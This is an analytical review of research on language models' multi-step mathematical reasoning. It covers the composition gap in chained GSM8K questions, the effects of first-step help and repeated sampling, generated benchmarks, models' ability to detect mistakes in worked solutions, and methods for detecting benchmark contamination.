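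Real errors are not independent. Some problems are harder than others at every step, which makes accuracy fall more slowly than the formula predicts. A model with 99% reliability per step on half the problems and 81% on the other half averages 90%, but it solves 55% of eight-step problems instead of the predicted 43%. Accuracy also falls more slowly if the model notices and fixes some of its mistakes. But each step may become less reliable as the model has more numbers to keep track of, which makes accuracy fall faster than *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. The formula is most useful as a baseline for spotting this extra loss.

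Early data fit the general pattern. In December 2023, Akter, Yu and colleagues gave four models the same GSM8K prompts and graded them the same way (*An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*). GPT-4 Turbo scored 92.7% and Mixtral 71.7%. GPT-4 Turbo stayed accurate on problems that needed a long chain of thought, while Mixtral's accuracy fell and was the lowest of the four on the longest chains. But GSM8K's answers were already public, and a model that had memorized them would do as well on long problems as on short ones. GPT-4 Turbo's steady accuracy therefore doesn't show whether it recalled the answers or reasoned reliably. Testing that requires long problems with unpublished answers.

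### Two questions in a chain

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, made such problems by joining pairs of GSM8K test questions. The answer to the first question, called X, is one of the numbers in the second. One pair goes from unicorns to lockers:

1. There are 27 unicorns. A third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female. How many is that? 27 ÷ 3 = 9, and two thirds of 9 is 6, so X = 6.
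2. Zack's locker is half as big as Timothy's, and Peter's is a quarter as big as Zack's. Peter's is X cubic inches. How big is Timothy's? Zack's is 6 × 4 = 24, so Timothy's is 24 × 2 = 48 cubic inches.

The first question keeps its original wording. The researchers changed a number in the second question and calculated the new answer by making the same change in a short program that solves it. They collected 16 attempts at each changed question from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. If fewer than four attempts matched the program's answer, the researchers checked the question by hand and rewrote it if it no longer made sense.

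Each model took three tests of 1,200 items: the original questions, the changed questions and the pairs. If *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub> are its accuracies on the two kinds of single question and *S*<sub>comp</sub> is its accuracy on the pairs, then

Δ = *S*<sub>comp</sub> − *S*<sub>1</sub> × *S*<sub>2</sub>.

A model that solves 90% of each kind of single question should solve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the pairs. If it solves only 67%, Δ is −14 points. The composition gap is the size of this shortfall, 14 points, which is the loss beyond ordinary compounding of errors. The 81% figure assumes that results on the two questions are independent. This is a safer assumption here than for steps within one problem, because the two questions are unrelated, so a hard first question doesn't usually come with a hard second one.

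| Larger or more expensive model | Composition gap | Smaller or cheaper model | Composition gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | GPT-4o mini | 14.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.8 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.3 |
| Llama3-70B | 4.9 | Llama3-8B | 27.5 |
| Gemma2-27B | 18.0 | Gemma2-9B | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 2.6 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.9 |

In the first four rows, Hosseini and colleagues report a gap 2 to 12 times as large for the cheaper model as for the other. GPT-4o mini nearly matches GPT-4o on GSM8K, so the single-question test barely reveals the difference. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves more than 80% of the competition problems in MATH but fewer than 60% of these grade-school pairs.

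For Mixtral and Phi-3-mini, the researchers published only a chart that ranks 23 models by gap. Mixtral's place in the chart puts its gap between 14.2 and 18.0 points. Phi-3-mini's gap is the largest, so it is at least 37.3 points.

On the original problems in GSM-Symbolic, GPT-4o scored 95% and Phi-3-mini 85%. If they did about as well on single questions here, compounding alone would lower their scores to 90% and 72% on pairs, a lead of 18 points for GPT-4o. After subtracting the composition gaps, GPT-4o would solve about 89% of pairs and Phi-3-mini at most 35%. By this rough estimate, the lead grows from 10 points on single questions to at least 54 on pairs, and compounding explains only 8 of the 44 or more added points.

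A composition gap measured in percentage points is hard to interpret for weak models. A model that solves 40% of single questions should solve 16% of pairs (40% of 40%), so its gap can't exceed 16 points even if it solves no pairs at all. Llama-2-7b solves 16% of GSM8K questions, which limits its gap to 2.6 points. A small gap is impressive only in a model that does well on single questions, as GPT-4o does.

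### Leaked answers or narrow training

Hosseini and colleagues argue that leaked test questions don't explain the large gaps. Most models scored about the same on the changed questions as on the originals, so they probably weren't relying on recalled answers.

The design of the test also makes leaks an unlikely cause of the composition gap. The first question has the same wording alone and in a pair, so a memorized answer is equally useful in both settings. The published answer to the second question is wrong in both. A leak could therefore create a gap only if the model recalled the first answer when the question appeared alone but not when it appeared in a pair. Even then, five points of inflation in *S*<sub>1</sub> would raise the expected accuracy on pairs by less than five points, and Phi-3-mini's gap is more than seven times that.

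But the changed questions still have the same format as GSM8K questions. A model trained on thousands of problems in that format could do equally well on the old and new numbers, then fail when given two questions together. The comparison rules out recall of answers as a major cause, but narrow training on the format could still be one.

Two other results point towards narrow training. The first is that instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised Gemma2-9B's accuracy by 22.8 points on GSM8K but only 4.8 on pairs. Mistral-7B gained 14.1 and 4.3 points, and Llama3-8B 25.1 and 12.6. The larger Llama3-70B gained 8.6 points on GSM8K and 19.0 on pairs. When scores are high, accuracy on pairs should rise faster than accuracy on single questions. For example, going from 75% to 90% on single questions should add about 25 points on pairs. The small models'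 gains on pairs are therefore even further below expectation than they look. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, however, since Mixtral behaved like the small models, with gains of 7.6 and 3.1 points.

The second result is more direct. The researchers took the version of Gemma2-27B without instruction tuning and trained it on GSM8K's official training questions. One run used solutions written by people, and the other used the model's own solutions that reached the right answer. In both runs, the model improved on GSM8K and the pairs for the first 100 parameter updates, but between 100 and 400 updates its GSM8K score kept rising while its accuracy on the pairs fell.

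This training data contained no test questions, so leaks can't explain the growing difference. Training aimed at the benchmark raised the public score while weakening a closely related skill. GSM1k, which copies GSM8K's style, would probably not reveal the problem. However, the experiment covers only one model and a few checkpoints, and its data was far narrower than a developer would use to build a general model. Phi-3-mini could have acquired its large composition gap this way, but nobody has tested whether it did.

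### Distraction and the second question

A model can go wrong at several points in a pair. Hosseini and colleagues began by comparing how often each model solved the first question alone and as part of a pair. Several models solved it less often in the pair, although the question was unchanged. They tended to miss small details, such as the word "each" or a rate given per month. The grader could extract an answer in nearly every case, so bad formatting was not the cause.

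Models also had trouble with the second question after solving the first one correctly. To test whether the extra text was the cause, the researchers gave four Llama3 and Gemma2 models two unrelated questions in one prompt. Accuracy on the second question barely fell, whereas it fell much more when the second question depended on the first answer.

The researchers conclude that models struggle with the second stage of a calculation. That seems right, but the dependent question also has a letter where an ordinary GSM8K question has a number. A small model trained on few word problems containing algebra might have trouble with "X cubic inches" even if it had the correct value, 6, for X. Supplying the correct value of X while leaving the letter in the question would test this.

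Writing a program instead of prose helped the small models most. The program solves the first question in one function, stores the result as X and uses it in a second function, so the computer does the arithmetic and carries the first answer into the second question. Accuracy on pairs rose by 69% in relative terms for Llama3-8B and 74% for Gemma2-9B, compared with 2% for Llama3-70B and 27% for Gemma2-27B. The same improvement is a larger relative gain for a model that starts with low accuracy. Still, a model must choose the right operations to write a working program, so the small models evidently knew how to set up many of the pairs they got wrong in prose.

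### The first step

Small models may also fail because they start badly and then build on the mistake. Jain, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *First-Step Advantage*, tested this on GSM8K by having GPT-4 write each solution up to the first equation. A small model then finished it.

The last column of the table gives a baseline from the compounding formula. If every problem had four equally hard steps, giving the model the first step would raise accuracy from *p*<sup>4</sup> to *p*<sup>3</sup>.

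| Model | Alone | With GPT-4's first step | Expected from removing one of four equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 10.5% | 23.3% | 18% |
| OLMo-7B | 13.6% | 37.9% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 49.5% | 51% |
| Gemma-7B | 46.6% | 63.5% | 56% |
| Phi-3-mini | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82% |

Jain and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence that starting correctly is especially important. OLMo-7B and Gemma-7B did gain more than the baseline predicts from having an average step done for them, but Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini gained slightly less. Llama-2-7b's result depends on the assumed number of steps, because with three instead of four the baseline rises to 22%, close to its actual score.

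GPT-4's first step could have given away the answer, so the researchers compared the result of that step with the final answer on 1,000 training questions. They matched only once. The quality of the guidance also mattered, as Phi-3-mini's score fell from 77.0% to 75.1% when the weaker Llama-2-70b supplied the first step.

Even with GPT-4's help on the first step, Llama-2-7b failed more than three-quarters of the problems. The first step accounts for about 13 points of its roughly 80-point deficit on GSM8K. Most of the remaining errors must come from later steps or from an inability to use a good first step.

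### Many attempts at the same problem

Language models usually pick each token with some randomness, so a model can fail a problem once and solve it on another try. Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4 led Mistral-7B by nearly 50 points on GSM8K when each model had one attempt per problem. When they drew 35 solutions per problem and counted it as solved if any reached the right answer, the lead shrank to less than 10 points. GPT-4 gained little from the extra attempts because its first one was usually right.

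In *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7b on 7,500 example problems for each test, then drew 256 solutions to every test question. At least one was correct for 97.7% of GSM8K questions and 72.0% of MATH-500 questions, but a single solution was correct only about 49% of the time on GSM8K and 7.9% on MATH-500. They conclude that the model already has strong mathematical ability and that its main problem is instability in producing correct solutions.

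Low reliability per step would produce this pattern. A model with a 43% chance of solving a long problem on each attempt would have a 94% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts.

Luck would also produce it. Many GSM8K answers are small whole numbers, and a model that makes 256 attempts can hit one by accident. If each attempt has a probability *q* of reaching the right number through bad reasoning, the chance of at least one lucky hit in *k* attempts is

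1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *q* at only 1%, 256 attempts give a 92% chance of a lucky hit, and 35 attempts give 30%.

Lucky answers seem rare in single attempts. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) examined 50 correct GSM8K solutions by LaMDA 137B, an early Google model, and found only one reached through incorrect reasoning. But even a low rate adds up over 256 attempts. Llama-2-7b got 49% of its solutions right, so if 2% of those were lucky, about 1% of all its attempts would be lucky. Spread evenly over the questions, that would be enough to produce the 92% above. One case in 50 is a very rough basis for an estimate, and luck is surely not spread evenly, but the 97.7% can't be taken as the share of problems the model knows how to solve.

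The effects of further training support the idea that small models lack consistency. Li and colleagues raised Llama-2-7b's single-attempt score on GSM8K to 82.6% by training it on 960,000 synthetic examples, while its success rate over 256 attempts stayed fairly constant. They also found that the extra data made each step more reliable. However, the success rate over 256 attempts was already close to 100%, so it couldn't have risen much whatever the model had learned.

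Repeated sampling doesn't remove the capability gap. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't pick the one correct solution out of 256, and the usual method, a majority vote, fails when most of the solutions reach the same wrong answer. But the samples suggest that part of GPT-4's lead over small models comes from reliably solving problems that they solve only occasionally, an advantage it could have without leaked questions.

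### Composition without written steps

GPT-4o's tiny composition gap on the GSM8K pairs depends on the model being able to write out its work. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) asked models for the final answer immediately. One task is to add 100 to a number and double the result, so 922 becomes 1,022 and then 2,044. Others are to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the capital of the country where a park lies, or the birth year of a book's author. The prompt contains ten solved examples.

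Among the cases where a model could do each part separately, they counted the share where it failed the whole task. This share isn't comparable with Δ, which is a difference in points. Averaged over four tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% to 39% between Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, and from 74% to 49% between OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 32 billion. Most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes, and Llama 3 didn't improve between 70 billion and 405 billion.

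GPT-4o failed in 49% of cases, no better than the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. OpenAI's o4-mini, which could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, failed in 18%. Frontier models therefore seem to do better on chained problems largely because they use written steps well, and much less because they can do several steps at once internally. Only one of the four tasks involves arithmetic, so these failure rates may not hold for word problems.

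### Freshly generated problems

A program can create new problems of any length, so researchers can easily test many steps without reusing published questions. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generated problems for 44 tasks and tested 101 models. The easy tasks include arithmetic, sorting and counting. In the medium tasks, the model continues number sequences. The hard tasks include Sudoku, logic puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks one at a time. Each task has more than 10<sup>15</sup> possible problems, so a model is very unlikely to have seen the one it gets.

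| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with tools | 97.3% | 81.6% | 71.8% | 83.6% | 2,599 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9% | 59.2% | 34.5% | 58.6% | 6,851 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 54.4% | 28.7% | 57.0% | 458 |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.6% | 38.0% | 14.7% | 42.1% | 538 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 60.7% | 26.2% | 8.3% | 31.7% | 1,310 |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.8% | 19.8% | 11.6% | 22.4% | 420 |
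| Mixtral 8x7B | 35.0% | 12.4% | 9.6% | 19.0% | 338 |

On the easy tasks, Phi-3-mini trails GPT-4o by 52 points and scores about the same as Mixtral, which it clearly beats on GSM8K. This fits the idea that its training prepared it for word problems in particular. But part of the difference may come from answer length. Phi-3-mini averages 89 tokens per answer on these tasks and GPT-4o averages 257, so Phi-3-mini may often be answering without working through the steps.

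Srivastava and colleagues say that models scoring above 90% on tests like GSM8K score only about 50% on "equivalent" generated tasks, and conclude that the older scores overestimate reasoning. But a Sudoku isn't equivalent to a word problem, so a low score on one is weak evidence of how much leaks inflated a score on the other. A task with new numbers can also still be familiar, since many textbooks give the standard method for the Tower of Hanoi.

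On the hard tasks, performance can fall much faster than simple compounding would predict. Moving a tower of five disks takes 31 moves, and moving six takes 63. If errors were independent, a model that succeeded 90% of the time with five disks would succeed about 81% of the time with six. Most of the open models did well with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more. Either each move became much less reliable in the longer puzzle, or the models abandoned the method partway through.

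By 2025 a small model, Qwen3-4B, scored slightly higher on these tasks than GPT-4o, a frontier model from 2024, while writing about 15 times as many tokens per answer. The problems were freshly generated, so leaks can't explain this result. Qwen3-4B's longer reasoning and better training are the likelier reasons. GPT-5 still scored 25 points higher than Qwen3-4B, but it could use computational tools. Without them its average fell to 66.8%, only about 8 points above Qwen3-4B's.

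Extra training in mathematics did not help consistently. Qwen2.5-Math scored below the general Qwen2.5 model of the same size by 4.3 points at 7 billion parameters and by 4.9 points at 72 billion. The researchers describe the mathematics models' lower scores as a pattern across sizes, but in their own results the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 27.7%, above its general counterpart's 19.5%.

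### Solving every step and failing the problem

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, September 2026) examined chaining on harder mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking divided each problem into milestones, which are intermediate results whose answers a program could check. Six models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters then attempted the milestones separately. They also attempted the full problem with no help, with a list of the milestones, and with the list plus every milestone's answer. Each model had eight attempts under each condition.

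For 33% to 48% of the 354 problems, depending on the model, the model solved every milestone separately but never solved the whole problem, even when the prompt included all the milestone answers. Wang and colleagues call this the composition gap too, but they measure it as a share of problems rather than a shortfall from a product of accuracies. After they removed apparent grading errors, the gap was still 24% to 37%.

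These shares would be lower on an ordinary set of problems, because this set includes only problems that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed eight times in a row while solving all their milestones. The researchers also left the final step, which combines the milestones into an answer, out of both the list of milestones and the separate tests. A model could therefore pass every milestone and still fail the problem because the last step was hard in itself.

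When the researchers rechecked 18 problems they had labeled as genuine failures to combine steps, they found fewer clear failures than the headline figures suggest. A different 8-billion-parameter model, given all the milestone answers, solved 16 of the 18 at least once, and five of the 18 had faulty reference answers. On one problem, the 8-billion-parameter model solved both milestones in all eight attempts, but it failed the full problem all eight times even when given both milestone answers. With the same help, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b solved it six times out of eight. Genuine failures to combine steps exist, but the study doesn't establish how common they are.

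The evidence that small models lack a plan is stronger. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on 38 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 that it had failed in an initial screening. With the correct list of milestones, it solved 17 of them. With a list from a different problem, or with generic advice to break the problem into parts, it solved 5. The correct list gave no intermediate answers, so the model still had to do the calculations. It could evidently carry out many steps that it had not attempted without the list.

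All these problems are public, and some may have leaked. A model that remembered the final answer would not need the milestones, so leaks would tend to hide composition failures. Size alone doesn't predict the failures either. Llama-3.3-70B failed this way on 48% of the problems, the same share as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used to choose them. The lowest share was 33%, for gpt-oss-20b, slightly below the 35% for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1. The study tested no closed frontier model, so it can't show whether GPT-5.4 itself would fail less often.

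## Finding and correcting mistakes in worked solutions

A right final answer doesn't show how a model reached it, so Singh, Nambi and Vineet (2024), in *Exposing the Achilles’ Heel*, gave models worked solutions that contained mistakes. Some models accepted a flawed solution but still gave the right answer, and the researchers suspected that those models were recalling answers from their training data. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below come from the extended version published at ACL, a computational linguistics conference (Singh, Nambi and Vineet, 2025).

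### Building the flawed solutions

Their test set, MWP-MISTAKE, takes questions from GSM8K, the three easiest levels of MATH, and two newer collections. MathBench, released in May 2024, provides multiple-choice questions at middle- and high-school level, and JEEBench, from 2023, provides harder ones from India's JEE Advanced engineering entrance exam. The 2025 version adds SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, but the averages below exclude it.

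GSM8K and MATH come with correct solutions. GPT-4 wrote solutions for the other two collections, and people checked them. A program then corrupted each of the 381 correct solutions in six ways. In one GSM8K problem, Gerald spends $100 a month on baseball supplies during a four-month season and earns $10 per chore. How many chores a month must he average in the off-season to pay for the supplies?

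| Step | Correct solution | Operations shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Money to save | 4 × 100 = 400 | 4 × 100 = 400 |
| Months available | 12 − 4 = 8 | 12 × 4 = 8 |
| Earnings needed per month | 400 / 8 = 50 | 400 − 8 = 50 |
| Chores per month | 50 / 10 = 5 | 50 / 10 = 5 |

The other five rules swap numbers within the solution, replace numbers with random ones, insert an unrelated step, reorder the steps, or delete one. The researchers concede that reordering and deleting steps don't introduce explicit errors, but still count the results as mistakes.

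They also collected 1,116 flawed solutions from Llama-2-7b-chat, Mixtral and Phi-3-mini. They kept only solutions that led to a wrong answer, and left that answer out. On Gerald's problem, Mixtral divided the $400 by $10 to get 40 chores but didn't then divide by the eight months. For the 2025 version, five volunteers checked that these solutions contained mistakes.

The original comparison covers GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Llama-2-7b-chat, Mixtral-8x7B and Phi-3-mini (128K-Instruct). The 2025 version adds five open models and OpenAI's o1. The researchers don't say which dated releases of the OpenAI models they used, but they list when each model's training data ends. The cutoff is October 2023 for GPT-4o and Phi-3-mini, August 2023 for Claude 3 Opus, and September 2021 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

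### Detecting mistakes and reaching the answer

In the main task, a model had to judge a solution, correct it if necessary and give the final answer. The next table shows detection as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed mistakes and false alarms. The first number in each cell covers the correct and rule-corrupted solutions together, and the second covers the small models' errors. The three models that made those errors have no second score.

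| Model | GSM8K | MATH | JEEBench | MathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.83 / 0.94 | 0.79 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.99 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.69 / 0.88 | 0.68 / 0.92 |
| GPT-4 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.90 | 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.51 / 0.90 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.34 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
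| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

This table shows how often the same models then gave the right final answer:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | JEEBench | MathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% / 84% | 89% / 79% | 38% / 41% | 87% / 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 97% / 86% | 85% / 90% | 42% / 32% | 90% / 50% |
| GPT-4 | 96% / 73% | 77% / 63% | 28% / 23% | 87% / 40% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85% / 40% | 62% / 20% | 18% / 11% | 72% / 19% |
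| Mixtral 8x7B | 82% | 60% | 10% | 66% |
| Phi-3-mini | 83% | 40% | 16% | 53% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 72% | 21% | 3% | 32% |

GPT-4o's first detection score averages 0.82 over the four collections, compared with 0.71 for Mixtral, 0.61 for Phi-3-mini and 0.17 for Llama-2-7b-chat. It beats Phi-3-mini by 0.21 in detection and by 30 percentage points in how often it gets the right final answer. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 detect mistakes about as well as Mixtral on average, but Claude 3 Opus gives the right answer 24 points more often than Mixtral, and GPT-4 18 points more often.

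The detection scores measure skill poorly because six of every seven solutions in the first set count as wrong. The paper's figures are consistent with an F1 score calculated separately for right and wrong solutions and averaged in proportion to how many there are of each. By that method, a checker that rejected every solution would score 0.79 on the first set and 1.00 on the small models' errors. GPT-4o scores 0.79 and 0.99 on JEEBench, and Singh and colleagues note that it often rejects correct solutions there.

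### From missed mistakes to memorized answers

The 2024 version contains the fullest statement of the contamination argument. With the 2025 scores, it runs as follows:

1. On GSM8K, GPT-4 is worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo at detecting mistakes (0.72 against 0.80).
2. GPT-4 nevertheless gives the right answer more often (96% against 85%).
3. A model that overlooks a mistake and follows the solution should get a wrong answer, so GPT-4's right answers must come from somewhere else. The researchers leave this premise unstated.
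4. Scores fall on MathBench and JEEBench, which are newer and therefore less likely to be in the training data.
5. GPT-4 may therefore have memorized GSM8K's answers.

GPT-4's low detection score depends on what counts as a mistake. The next table groups the GSM8K results by type of corruption. The paper calls the underlying numbers F1 scores, but they reproduce its overall scores only if each one is the share of solutions judged correctly.

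| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Changed numbers or operations caught | Reordered, missing or unrelated steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 94% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 82% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 82% | 71% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 94% | 86% | 59% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83% | 72% | 61% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 57% | 65% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 100% | 1% | 3% |

GPT-4 catches changed numbers and operations as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo and flags fewer correct solutions as wrong. It scores lower overall because it accepts solutions whose steps are out of order, incomplete or include an irrelevant line. A teacher might accept some of those too. The lower score that first suggested contamination therefore mostly reflects a difference in strictness.

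A model can also give the right answer without noticing the mistake, because the corrupted solution often still contains that answer. All six corrupted versions of Gerald's solution include "50 / 10 = 5", so a model can simply copy the 5. Llama-2-7b-chat apparently did this often. It caught almost none of the mistakes on GSM8K but gave the right answer 72% of the time, although Llama-2-7b solves only about 16% of GSM8K by itself. On wrong solutions written by small models, which don't contain the right answer, GPT-4's accuracy falls to 73% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's to 40%. Those questions are also harder on average, since a small model had already failed them.

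Comparisons with newer collections give mixed results. GPT-4 does better on MathBench than on MATH in the first set of solutions (87% against 77%), but worse on the small models' errors (40% against 63%). JEEBench is much harder than GSM8K, so low scores there are expected even without contamination. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered 86% of the JEEBench questions in the first set, compared with 38% for GPT-4o, which suggests that the questions mainly required more reasoning. The exam questions are also older than the benchmark itself.

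The dates make memorization by GPT-4 less likely but don't rule it out. Singh and colleagues date GSM8K's release to November 2021, two months after they say GPT-4's training data ends. But OpenAI mixed GSM8K's official training problems into that data, so it includes some later material.

Another problem with the argument is that a model that had memorized GSM8K's official solution could compare it with the flawed one, which should make the mistake easier to find. Missed mistakes are therefore evidence against memorization of the whole solution. If the model memorized anything, it either recalls the answer without the steps or doesn't use what it recalls when judging.

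### A test for memorized text

Singh and colleagues also measured memorization more directly. They gave each model a question and the first half of the solution, and asked for the second half. One prompt named the dataset and told the model to reproduce the original text, and the other did neither. They scored the overlap with the original using ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences from 0 to 1. They took higher overlap under the first prompt as a sign of contamination.

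On GSM8K, naming the dataset raised GPT-4o's overlap from 0.44 to 0.57 and GPT-4's from 0.56 to 0.67. Phi-3-mini's stayed at 0.32, and Llama-2-7b-chat's fell from 0.28 to 0.26. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o is significantly contaminated and that the small models are contaminated little or not at all.

A model that has learned how GSM8K's solutions tag each calculation can match the original solution more closely when the prompt names the dataset, even if the question was not in its training data. In the researchers' own example, GPT-4o added the tags only when the prompt named GSM8K, and it wrote 60 × 9 where the original has 9 × 60.

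The small models' flawed solutions serve as a control because they were written for this study, so GPT-4o can't have memorized them. Naming the dataset still raised GPT-4o's overlap with the flawed MATH solutions from 0.38 to 0.51, the same increase as for GSM8K's original solutions. The increase for MATH's original solutions was larger, at 0.19, so some memorization remains possible. The method also can't rule out leaks in the newer collections, MathBench and JEEBench. GPT-4 wrote their solutions for the study, so there was no original text to recall even if the questions had leaked.

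### Solving afresh and checking badly

GPT-4 could have ignored the given solution and solved the problem again. Its results on GSM1k show that it can solve such problems without recalling GSM8K's answers.

Singh and colleagues observed in 2024 that GPT-4o writes its own steps when it corrects a solution. On MATH, its successful corrections share less wording with the official solutions than those of the five other models in the comparison. This suggests that GPT-4o isn't reciting the official solutions, though it could still be recalling the answers alone.

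The results of a second task, which asked for a verdict and an answer but no correction, also fit this explanation. On GSM8K questions with small models' errors, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84% to 61%. A model should be able to give a memorized answer without writing out a correction, but solving the problem again takes written steps. However, the prompt told GPT-4o to base its answer on the solution provided, so it may have followed a wrong solution because it was told to.

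Models may also be poor at checking for reasons unrelated to leaks. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examines how four small models, including Phi-3-mini, check simple sums such as 5 + 8 = 13. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and the researchers traced which parts of each model affected its verdict. The models checked the solution mostly in the middle layers, relying on whether its numbers matched one another, but worked out the sum itself mainly in later layers. When the researchers copied information from the later layers into earlier ones, the models became much better at detecting errors.

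A model can therefore be able to add two numbers and still fail to detect a wrong sum. The researchers generated these problems from templates, so leaked test answers don't explain the failures. But the models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, so GPT-4 may check solutions differently.

Given these alternatives, MWP-MISTAKE is weak evidence that frontier models memorized GSM8K. It is better evidence of the capability gap. GPT-4o caught 94% of the changed numbers and operations, while Phi-3-mini caught 57%. Recalling a final answer wouldn't help much in finding a mistake in a solution that already contained that answer.

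### Step-checking since 2025

Later tests use much harder mathematics and mistakes that models made on their own. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from olympiads and other contests. Mathematically trained annotators spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps. A step counts as wrong if it contains an error, lacks adequate justification or depends on an earlier error.

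Most of the solutions are to open-ended problems, so that a checker can't succeed by recalling a final answer. Pandit and colleagues thus assume that memorization could make a model look better at finding mistakes, whereas the MWP-MISTAKE argument is that missed mistakes are a sign of memorization.

| Checker | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% |
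| gpt-oss-20B | 93.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.0% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 13.2% |

Weak checkers accept almost everything. GPT-5 catches twice as many wrong steps as Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-8B catches more than GPT-4.1, a closed model that doesn't write a long chain of thought before answering. Longer reasoning also helps within a single model. Raising the reasoning setting of the open model gpt-oss-120B from low to high improved its combined score from 61.5 to 74.6. Majority voting over many quick judgments barely helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

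Pandit and colleagues also report that models judge a higher share of steps correctly than they write correctly, and conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving. Their measure favors this conclusion. If a model writes 60% of its steps correctly and then accepts every step, it also judges 60% correctly. It scores higher at checking than at solving if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones.

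A model that writes proofs well doesn't always check them well. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing university-level proofs and on judging 888 model-written proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 came second to GPT-5.5 at writing undergraduate proofs, but it rejected only 37.9% of the invalid proofs, compared with 73.3% for GPT-5.5. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 70.6%. When models also had to give a sound explanation of the error, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both fell to about 55%.

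In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 deliberately flawed solutions to the six 2025 USAMO problems and asked 20 models to grade them from 0 to 7. Two human experts gave grades within one point of each other 85% of the time. No model agreed with the experts as closely as they agreed with each other.

The newest frontier models remain well ahead of small ones. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had models judge whole solutions from Hard2Verify and averaged their accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 85.5% and the small model Qwen3-4B 37.1%. Guessing would score 50%, so Qwen3-4B probably lost many points for badly formatted answers, which counted as wrong. On ProcessBench, an older test with shorter solutions, Claude Fable 5.1 led Qwen3-4B by only about 10 points.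 GPT-5 scored 89.7% on the same Hard2Verify task in 2025, but with a different prompt, so these results don't show whether frontier models have become better or worse at it.

The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-4B in two ways. Training it on proofs with every step labeled correct or incorrect raised its Hard2Verify score to 72.8%. Training it to solve problems raised its accuracy on a separate set of problems from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its Hard2Verify score fell slightly, to 33.6%. A model can get much better at solving problems without getting better at finding mistakes, so a large difference between the two skills is not by itself evidence of memorized answers.

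## Traces of test questions inside models

A model's score can fall on new or altered problems for many reasons besides a leak. Researchers can also look for the leaked text itself, in the training data or in a model's output. A model that recites a long test question word for word has almost certainly trained on it, though that doesn't show how much that training raised its score.

### Four ways to look for leaked text

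The most direct method is to search the training data for strings from each test question, counting any match above a chosen length as a hit. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, took three random 50-character strings from each test question, and counted the question as leaked if any of the three appeared in the training data. This method misses reworded and translated copies, and it can raise a false alarm when two unrelated problems share a long stock phrase. Only someone who has the training data can use it.

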